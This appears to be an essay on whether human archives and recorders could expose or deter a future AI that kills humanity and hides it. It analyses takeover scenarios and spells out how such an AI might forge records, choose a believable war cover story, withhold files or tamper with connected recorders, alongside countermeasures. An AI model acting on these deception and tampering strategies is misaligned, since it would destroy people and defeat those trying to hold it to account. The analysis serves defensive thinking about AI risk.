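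The designers confirmed the amino acids but would not say why they chose them. By October 2024 the volunteers had not agreed on a meaning, according to CNN's *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded*. Ken Chaffin liked the idea that life spreads between planets, while Keli thought the aliens might just be saying hello.

The designers made the message difficult on purpose, so an archive built to be understood should be easier to read. But solving the message also depended on a shared education, since Ken Chaffin recognised the amino acids from school chemistry.

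Frank Drake's tests also show how much the reader's background matters. Before sending the Arecibo message, he showed it to Carl Sagan, who had not helped to write it. *40 Years Ago, Earth Beamed Its First Postcard to the Stars*, by Drake's daughter Nadia Drake (2014), reports that Sagan quickly got almost everything right except the chemistry, which biochemists later recognised almost at once. Scientific American's article on A Sign in Space instead reports that none of Drake's colleagues could read the message. That account may stem from confusion with a 551-bit message he had sent colleagues years earlier, which only the engineer Bernard Oliver decoded, according to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*.

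A message does not need pictures to be readable. In a test reported in *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote about 75,000 bits in an invented language of numbers and logic, and Reddick tried to decipher it. They removed the first 10–20% to imitate a listener who tuned in late. Reddick noticed two strings that occurred equally often and worked out that they were opening and closing brackets. From there she deciphered the equals sign, arithmetic, the chemical elements, and finally a description of the Sun and its planets. It took her about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper, and she found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Of five undergraduates who tried for up to an hour, three identified the brackets.

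Reddick found one of the Cosmic Call messages trivial by comparison, because she only had to adjust the width of a text window until the pictures lined up. Another reader understood a Cosmic Call message well enough to find a mistake in it before the transmission, but too late to correct it, according to the maths magazine Plus. Software can also find the right width. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a score that picked out the correct grid for the Arecibo message without any examples of human pictures.

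*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes a larger test. In 2016, Heller posted a message of 1.9 million bits online with six questions about its supposed senders, such as how tall they were. He received 66 correct solutions in less than six weeks, about half of them worked out independently. None came from Africa, China or India, perhaps because he had posted the challenge in English. Heller acknowledges that the questions may have guided the solvers and that a blind test is impossible because all humans now share so much knowledge.

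All these tests used human readers and mostly concerned numbers, atoms and simple pictures. Busch and Reddick ended by asking how much data a reader would need to understand more complicated ideas. The reader might need a whole library, since a word like "treaty" becomes clearer with each document that uses it. An observer with good computers could look for patterns in how words are used across millions of books, so archive builders have a reason to include a lot of ordinary text as well as a dictionary.

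### Who made the archive?

Suppose the visitors can read human writing and find an archive in a mine, on a planet that an AI has controlled for 500 years. They would have to ask whether the AI wrote it. The AI could have planted a false archive to support its cover story. If the archive is genuine and contradicts that story, the AI could claim that a rival AI forged it. People already use the existence of AI forgeries to dismiss real photographs, and the advantage this gives liars is known as the liar's dividend.

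The visitors could look for four kinds of evidence that humans made the archive:

| Evidence | What the observer has to trust | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Physical age | That nobody has aged the material artificially | A good laboratory |
| Agreement among distant archives | That the AI did not reach them all | Access to every archive the observer might find, and a consistent false history |
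| Timestamp | The hash function and the anchor | A second preimage, or control of the anchor |
| A signal the observer received | The observer's own instruments and records | Access to those records |

Physical age is the weakest evidence that a record is authentic when a capable AI might have forged it. Such an AI could probably fake both the radiation dose used to date a ceramic tablet and the uranium decay used to date a Golden Record.

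Agreement among archives is better evidence if their makers worked separately. The text of Wikipedia is in the Arctic vault and on the Moon. If the copies match, an observer can infer that nobody altered just one of them, but still has only one source for what the articles describe. A newspaper, a court file and a private letter that mention the same strike would be three separate sources.

Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes how the lab's researchers linked Christopher Morris's photograph of a screaming soldier during the 1989 US invasion of Panama to the contact sheet, Morris's recorded testimony and his press credentials. The links carry digital signatures and timestamps, so separating the photograph from its context leaves a detectable break.

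An AI could invent a similar set of documents, but keeping the set consistent gets harder as it grows. A thousand documents form about 500,000 pairs, and any pair could contain a contradiction. Nobody knows how large a history an AI could invent without mistakes. A few contradictions would not prove forgery, because genuine witnesses also disagree.

With a timestamp, the visitors would not have to judge the contents, but they would have to trust that the AI had not changed the anchor or broken the hash function.

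Only a signal that the observer received directly avoids all these assumptions. The observer can tell from the arrival time that Yevpatoria's 2003 message predates the AI, and the AI never handles the recording. The observer can also compare recordings from several telescopes. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026) reports that multiple observatories did this with the Mars broadcast. The observer has to trust only its own telescopes, clocks and archives, provided it keeps them out of the AI's reach later.

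The signal still would not prove that the senders told the truth. In 2023 the telescopes accurately recorded a message that an artist and her colleagues had written as if it came from aliens. A listener can use a telescope to check what a message from Earth says about the planets, but senders who describe the planets accurately may still lie about their wars.

### Files full of unicorns

An observer might find excellent evidence and still reject it. A commenter on the forum post that timestamped two pirate libraries asked readers to imagine checking the hashes, opening the old files, and finding pink unicorns described everywhere as common animals that people had seen, studied and filmed. The commenter doubted that people would have the courage to believe verified files that contradicted their own memories. If they didn't, an AI would find it easier to persuade everyone of a false past, perhaps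 with a little forged evidence, than to hunt down every true record, and it might ignore the timestamped files.

Rejecting the files could even be reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such files if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that unicorns existed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody has beaten the timestamp and planted unicorn stories. The reader then finds unicorns described as real in the files. If unicorns existed, the files would almost certainly mention them, so these descriptions are about a thousand times as likely if unicorns existed as if they didn't. That raises the odds that unicorns existed from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so the reader should still think somebody has forged the files.

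Visitors who knew nothing about Earth might start with even odds that unicorns had existed, and after reading the same files they should favour unicorns by a thousand to one. The objection therefore applies mainly to observers who already have firm beliefs about Earth's past. The grandchildren of human survivors would be especially vulnerable if the AI had educated them. A rival AI trained on old human text would be harder to fool, because it might already believe something close to the truth.

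But if the AI met the visitors first and spent a century telling them the truth about everything they could check, they might trust its history of humanity too. It could also choose a cover story they would already find plausible. Visitors who had seen several dead civilizations might believe that one more had destroyed itself. A species that evolved after the AI was gone would have no such beliefs, unless it found the AI's account first.

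Persuading observers is likely to be easier than forging records when there are few observers and the AI reaches them early. The AI does not have to find any hidden disks. However, it has to persuade each new observer, whereas it only has to destroy an archive once.

Leaving the true records alone is also risky for the AI, because observers can test them. If unicorns were common, old riverbeds should contain unicorn bones. More realistically, the files might mention a town, a mine or a cemetery that is missing from the AI's account, and the observer could dig there. Suppose each successful dig is ten times as likely if the files are genuine as if they are fake. Three independent successes would then raise a sceptical reader's odds that the files are genuine from one in a thousand to even. To prevent this, the AI would also have to remove the physical evidence, which is the work it was trying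 to avoid by using persuasion.

### What the records leave out

A genuine record can mislead an observer who believes it, because its makers may have left things out. The Golden Record has 115 pictures, greetings in 55 languages and 90 minutes of music. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Is on Voyager’s Golden Record?*, the record's makers left out war partly because they feared that pictures of it would seem aggressive, and they mostly avoided politics and religion. They also left out disease, crime and poverty.

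Ann Druyan, one of the makers, wanted a tougher portrait. She and Timothy Ferris had heard a recording of a First World War soldier giving the order to launch mustard gas, and it made her question how realistic the record should be. The makers left the recording out.

The anthropologist John Traphagan, quoted in KUST Review, objects that "lying by omission is a form of dishonesty". He imagines aliens who like the Golden Record, visit Earth, find the suffering and pollution, and conclude that humans meant to deceive them. An AI could easily encourage this conclusion by showing visitors the record next to genuine newsreels. It could also point out that Kurt Waldheim, who recorded a greeting for it as head of the United Nations, had been an officer in a German army unit guilty of war crimes. The record's makers did not know this in 1977.

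The makers tried to represent many cultures and calculated that the greeting languages covered 87% of the world's population. But they counted some former colonies under the colonial language, such as Tanzania under English, and included no indigenous language of North America or Oceania.

Spivack's approach for the lunar libraries is to "curate the curators" by taking whole collections that other people have assembled. He thinks the result is not particularly biased towards the West, but he gives no figures, and the collections he names suggest otherwise. Most of Project Gutenberg's books are in English, and the foundation's descriptions of its Moon libraries mention the English Wikipedia. Web archives have a similar gap, because people who never go online appear in them mostly through what others write. Someone who found the same chapters of Genesis in hundreds of languages on the Rosetta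 Disk might wrongly conclude that all those peoples shared one religion.

Institutions also turn away records they would like to keep. According to Starling Lab, at least one photojournalist a week offers an archive to the Library of Congress, which can acquire only one every five years, or about one in 260. Morris keeps his collection of nearly 700,000 images in filing cabinets that he is ready to load into a truck if a hurricane comes.

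These gaps would help an AI, because its cover story is hardest to disprove where there are few records. It could blame the final war on a region whose people barely appear in the archives.

### A flattering portrait or a bulk collection

Heller wants interstellar messages to be concise and balanced. He opposes sending the whole internet because it would reveal military weaknesses and other things "meant for humans only". This is sensible while the senders still have something to defend. But if a record is meant to outlast its makers, a bulk collection has the advantage of being harder to dismiss as propaganda, because few propagandists would include so much evidence against themselves.

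In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The Golden Record's makers ruled out a picture of the massacre, but a newspaper archive would cover the killings, the year before the public heard of them, and the protests and investigations after soldiers wrote letters about what had happened. An observer could learn from the archive that some humans committed atrocities and others tried to expose them.

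An AI could portray humans as violent by quoting only records of atrocities. If just one in 10,000 of the Internet Archive's 750 million timestamped files described an atrocity, the AI could present 75,000 genuine documents, each with a valid proof of its date. The Golden Record contains far less that it could quote. But the AI would have other sources, so keeping unflattering material out of an archive would mostly deprive the observer of context for what the AI quoted.

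The observer's best defence is to choose what to read at random. A random sample of 1,000 files would show what share of the collection concerns violence, to within about three percentage points. It would not show how violent people were, because newspapers report murders and leave out uneventful days. Death registers would be more useful. In most recent years, violence, including war, has caused only about one death in a hundred worldwide, which an observer could hardly guess from front pages. Many poor countries keep incomplete registers, so this evidence would be weaker for them.

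Random choice also helps if the AI is the one handing over the files. With a trusted catalogue of titles and hashes, the observer can pick entries and ask for them. If the AI is withholding a fraction f of the collection, the chance that n random requests include at least one withheld file is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If the AI is withholding 1% of the files, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the AI said that the missing file had burned, the observer could make thousands more requests and compare the titles of the missing files. A fire might destroy one building or one city's papers, but it would not destroy only the reports of peace talks.

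## Whether the records would change what an AI does

A genuine record could inform an observer after an AI had mistreated humanity, or it could deter the AI beforehand. It can inform an observer only if it survives until somebody finds and reads it, but it can deter an AI that merely thinks this might happen. An archive that doesn't exist could therefore deter an AI that believed it did. A secret archive could not deter anyone, though it could still inform someone who happened to find it.

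### Three cover stories

Suppose an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, as in *AI 2027*. Visitors arrive centuries later and find a record that humans closed at the end of 2026, with enough evidence of its origin to convince them it is genuine. Whether the record exposes the AI depends on what the AI has told them.

The AI might say that humans never existed, and that it grew out of machines left by a passing probe. Almost any single record would contradict this, such as a nickel disc on the Moon, the Golden Record or a recording of the Arecibo message. The AI would have to find every trace of humanity to keep the visitors from finding one. If they did find one, the AI could still claim to have written it as fiction. That might explain a few diagrams, but it would be a strange explanation for millions of files that included parking fines and gas bills.

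A more careful AI might say that humans were few and violent. A census or a telephone directory would disprove the first claim, but the second is harder to disprove because violence is a matter of degree and the record would contain many wars. Death registers could show that violence caused only a small share of deaths, but the visitors would still conclude, correctly, that humans could kill one another in enormous numbers.

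The AI could then revise its story to say that humans were numerous in 2026 and dwindled afterwards, but it would have to add a catastrophe to explain a fall from eight billion people to a few thousand by mid-2030. Only about 0.8% of people die in an ordinary year, so even if nobody had a child after 2026, about 97% of those alive then would still have been alive in mid-2030.

That leads to the story that humans flourished and then died in a war among themselves. A record that ends in 2026 cannot contradict this story. It even helps the AI, which could show the visitors newspaper reports of some 12,000 nuclear warheads as evidence that such a war was likely.

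The same record would contain warnings about AI, including *AI 2027*, so the visitors would at least have another explanation to consider. But people in 2026 also published many warnings about nuclear war and engineered diseases. All of these warnings would be in the record whichever disaster happened, so they would hardly help the visitors decide which one did. The visitors might still learn from them what to look for. If the AI blamed a nuclear war, for example, the visitors could use the record to locate missile silos and check whether anyone had fired the missiles, although the AI would have had centuries to empty the silos.

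A pre-AI record therefore forces the AI to fit its false history into the time between the last honest entry and the takeover, which is three and a half years in this example. Sealing a new record every month would reduce that to a month or less. This would rule out slow stories, such as one in which humans gradually stopped having children and left the planet to their machines, but not an invented war, since a war can start and finish within a month.

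### An AI that reads the evidence first

The AI can also choose its story after reading most of the evidence. It will know what Wikipedia and the newspapers contained, and which archives have copies. Unless it thinks it has removed every trace of humanity, it has no reason to claim that humans never existed when it could tell the war story instead. Public records may mainly lead the AI to tell a more believable lie.

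A collection that the AI had never read would be harder to prepare for. A library could seal thousands of handwritten diaries without scanning them. If it wanted to timestamp them, it would have to photograph them with a camera and computer that had never been online, publish only the hash of the images, and seal the images with the diaries. The AI would know that the collection existed but not what the diaries said, so it could still tell the war story but would have to stay vague about everyday life before 2026.

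### When the risk of exposure deters an AI

Suppose an AI can either treat humans well, at a cost c, or mistreat them and hide it. If others find out, the AI loses L, and it estimates the probability of this as q. The threat of exposure deters an AI that cares only about its own gains and losses when

qL > c

A record affects this choice only by raising q. If the AI's estimate is q<sub>0</sub> without the record and q<sub>1</sub> with it, the record changes what the AI does only when

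q<sub>0</sub>L < c < q<sub>1</sub>L

The record can change what the AI does only if good treatment requires the AI to give up between q<sub>0</sub>L and q<sub>1</sub>L. Below that range, the AI would have behaved well anyway, and above it, the AI will behave badly despite the record.

The following examples use invented numbers to illustrate the formula. Losses are given as shares of all the resources the AI ever expects to control. The AI loses 0.001% by leaving humans the Earth and would lose 1% if exposed, because others would refuse to trade with it. It thinks there is a 1% chance that visitors who care about such things will ever come. If they come, they have a 5% chance of discovering the truth without the record and a 20% chance with it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a q of 0.05% without the record and 0.2% with it.

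In the second example, the AI also sees a 0.5% chance that humans, if spared, would build a rival AI that took everything from it.

| | Humans are harmless | Humans might build a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of good treatment (c) | 0.001% | About 0.5% |
| Loss if exposed (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of exposure needed to deter the AI (c ÷ L) | 0.1% | About 50% |
| Probability without the record | 0.05% | 0.05% |
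| Probability with the record | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| What the record changes | The AI treats humans well | Nothing |

If humans might build a rival to the AI, even a perfect record would not persuade it to spare them, because the record could not raise q above 1%, the chance that visitors come at all. Records can change the AI's decision only if it would lose almost nothing by sparing humans.

The favourable example is optimistic about how much the record would help. A record that ends in 2026 does not contradict the war story, so it might raise the visitors' chance of discovering the truth from 5% to only 8%. That would make q 0.08%, too low to deter the AI even when humans are harmless.

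An impatient AI would be harder to deter. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, a loss 1,000 years away would count about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same loss today. The visitors in these examples may take much longer than 1,000 years to arrive.

An AI may also have options besides good treatment and concealment. If visitors would object more to the lie than to the killing, it could kill people and admit it. Or it could keep a few thousand people in comfort and present them as the whole of humanity. A pre-AI record would help against that deception, because it would tell visitors that there had been eight billion people, and they could ask what happened to the others.

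### Sparing humans as a hedge

Some writers on AI risk argue that even an AI with no concern for humans might spare them as a hedge, because it cannot rule out meeting anyone else. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", some civilizations expand through space very fast, but they are so rare and so recent that their light has not reached Earth yet. An AI expanding from Earth might meet them in roughly a billion years. They might regard an AI that had killed its makers as too ruthless to trust, and shut it out of alliances or attack it. Since killing humans is irreversible, an AI that is unsure can spare them and still kill them later.

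The strength of this motive depends on how the AI makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare humans when others are likely enough to find out and respond, as in the formula above. If it treats its choices as evidence about what kind of agent it is, it could either spare humans, which might suggest that it is the kind that gets along with others, or kill them, which might suggest that it is the kind that wins.

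The motive to spare humans is strongest for an AI that expects similar AIs elsewhere to reason exactly as it does. In deciding whether to spare its makers, it would in effect be deciding for all those AIs, and it might prefer that they be trustworthy. But its reasoning does not depend on anyone finding out what it did, so human archives would make little difference to it. Archives would also make little difference to an AI that suspected it was in a simulation run by someone testing its character, since the tester could see everything. They matter most to an AI that considers only consequences, which has the weakest motive to spare humans.

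Another problem, which one proponent of the argument admits, is that visitors may be unable to tell thriving people from people the AI has altered to look happy. If the evidence is easy to fake, the AI could kill everyone and fabricate proof of their well-being. Other AIs might foresee this and stop asking for proof, and then no AI would gain anything by sparing its makers. The proponent has no strong reply, but suggests that an AI that did treat humans well would want to make this easy to check, and might welcome outside observers or build durable records of its own.

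Old archives would strengthen this reply. An AI that had looked after humans for a thousand years could introduce visitors to people whose languages, surnames and laws had visibly developed from those in a record of 2026. A dishonest AI would have to invent a thousand years of history to connect its fake population to the same record, which is much more work than inventing one war. An honest AI would also have a reason to protect the archives, so visitors might become suspicious if the archive in the Hallstatt salt mine were missing. But an AI telling the war story could leave the archives alone too, so finding them intact would not prove the AI honest.

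### Observers who never come or don't care

The hedge is worthless if there is no other civilization to meet. Nobody has found any sign of one, and an AI that searched the sky for a million years without success would lower its estimate of q. The AI therefore has a reason to wait, since it would know more later. But waiting might spare the humans only until the AI was confident that it was alone.

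Visitors might also not care how humans were treated. Humans have rarely let the treatment of honeybees affect their diplomacy, and advanced AIs might give humans no more weight when negotiating with one another. Or the visitors might take sides according to how humans and the AI had treated each other. The record could then hurt the humans' case, since it would show people retraining AI systems, selling them and switching them off.

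Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there may be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements amount to norms, and that humans may have both selfish and moral reasons to build an AI that respects them. An AI that thought this possible might fear punishment for killing its makers. But Bostrom also suggests that it may be objectionable to promote only the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, so the norms might not give an AI's makers any special protection. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want, and about whether they would come to think alike.

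Another objection is that visitors might not need historical evidence, because AIs could inspect each other's minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that two AIs could do this directly, or jointly supervise the building of a third that both trust. Defenders of the hedge reply that an AI would be reluctant to open its mind to a possibly more capable stranger, which might find weaknesses to exploit. The stranger might also be able to fake the contents of its own mind.

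If alien visitors could inspect the AI's mind, human archives would matter less, because the visitors could find its memories of what it did in 2030. This would not necessarily help the AI. An AI would probably keep an accurate history for its own use, since studying how it and its makers arose could help it predict what aliens are like. But visitors who could verify that the AI would keep its promises might no longer care about its past.

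### Asking aliens to hold the AI to account

People could also try to make the consequences of exposure worse for the AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (James_Miller and avturchin, 2025) proposes using existing transmitters to tell other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a hostile AI. The message would advise listeners not to run code or build anything from instructions sent from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise that humans would do the same for any AI the listeners built.

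If listeners agreed to this bargain, L would rise. The warning about code would also reduce what the AI could gain from a takeover, because its fastest way to spread might be to send other civilizations a signal that tricked them into building a copy of it.

James_Miller and avturchin suggest sending messages to distant targets such as the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away. An AI would have to wait about five million years to be sure that nobody there would answer. In the post's comments, a defender of the plan compares it to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack in the room is about to kill you. You don't know whether there are police outside, but you hope to make Jack hesitate.

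Critics of the plan objected that the transmission would take far too much energy, and that nearby aliens would already know what was happening on Earth. Billingham and Benford's formula supports the energy objection. To read a message sent from Earth with the power and speed of the Arecibo message, a listener in Andromeda would need a perfect dish about 5,000 kilometres across, wider than the Moon. The plan's defender hoped that aliens might have receivers as large as a Dyson sphere, a structure built around an entire star. The AI can do the same calculation, so the message would deter it only if it thought such receivers might exist.

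If aliens did hear the warning, it would help against the war story in a way that an ordinary archive could not, because they would arrive already suspicious of the AI. But James_Miller and avturchin acknowledge that if humans built a trustworthy AI, the warning might lead aliens to distrust everything Earth sent afterwards.

### Records that keep running

People would need a record of the takeover itself to contradict the war story. An AI that expected such a record to survive would also have much more to fear from it than from an archive that ended in 2026.

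Earth's Black Box, a steel monolith planned for Tasmania, is meant to keep recording until civilization ends. Its makers want it to document humanity's path to environmental collapse and did not have AI in mind. It began as a joint project of the University of Tasmania, the communications company Clemenger BBDO and an art collective called the Glue Society, according to Tom's Guide's *Earth’s Black Box is built to survive our apocalypse while recording it*. The early design was 10 metres long and held hard drives inside a steel shell 7.5 centimetres thick. *A Monolith Designed to Record Civilization’s Downfall Is Finally Taking Shape* (Lapointe, 2026) describes the current design as 16 metres long and 4 metres high, made of reinforced steel and concrete, with 36 solar panels under toughened glass.

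The project is years late. Its backers announced it in December 2021 and expected it to be fully running in 2022. They later missed another deadline, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Earth’s Black Box set to monitor climate change effects*. In June 2026 workers were assembling the parts, and the Australian non-profit Rouser Lab planned to install the monolith at the edge of a remote airfield that December.

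Recording started without the monolith. The hard drives' records began with the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, according to Screenshot's *Earth is getting a black box to record doomsday for future civilisations*. The drives were also meant to collect older climate data from the internet. The developers expected room for 30 to 50 years of data and were considering engraved steel plates that might last for hundreds or thousands of years. Dazed reports that they also considered a built-in reader that would turn on when sunlight reached it, for finders without a suitable computer.

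The box's thick steel cannot keep out false data that arrives through the internet connection, although Rouser Lab says the box will withstand "every possible threat", including attack. An AI confined to connected computers could change news reports and measurements before the box collected them. It might also break into the box and alter the records already there. Tom's Guide touches on this risk, hoping that the makers have good antivirus protection. Dazed describes plans to let visitors to the site connect to the box wirelessly, which might give an intruder another way in.

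A sealed archive accepts no new data, so it avoids these risks but cannot record later events. An AI can also exploit the rule for when a live recorder stops. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger's lunar recorder would never bury its last disk if the AI kept transmitting.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* compares its proposed data store to an aircraft's black box. Investigators trust a flight recorder because its readings come from the aircraft's own instruments. A data store that depends on the internet is more like a recorder that stores whatever the pilot dictates, so after a takeover, whoever had seized control would decide what it recorded.

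A recorder designed with an AI in mind would therefore have its own instruments, no incoming connection, and discs that nobody could rewrite. If the AI blamed a nuclear war, the recorder's air filters could show there had been no fallout. The instruments would be less useful if the AI blamed a biological war, because they could show that radio stations fell silent within a few days of one another, but not who had released the disease.

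An AI with machines all over the Earth could still send one to the airfield to replace the whole box, so several small recorders in secret places would be safer than one famous monolith. They would need power for years without giving off enough heat or radio noise for the AI to find them.

People can also keep a running record without electronics, as the archivists of the Warsaw Ghetto did for years. But people dying in a fast pandemic might have only days, and few of them would know that an AI had caused it.
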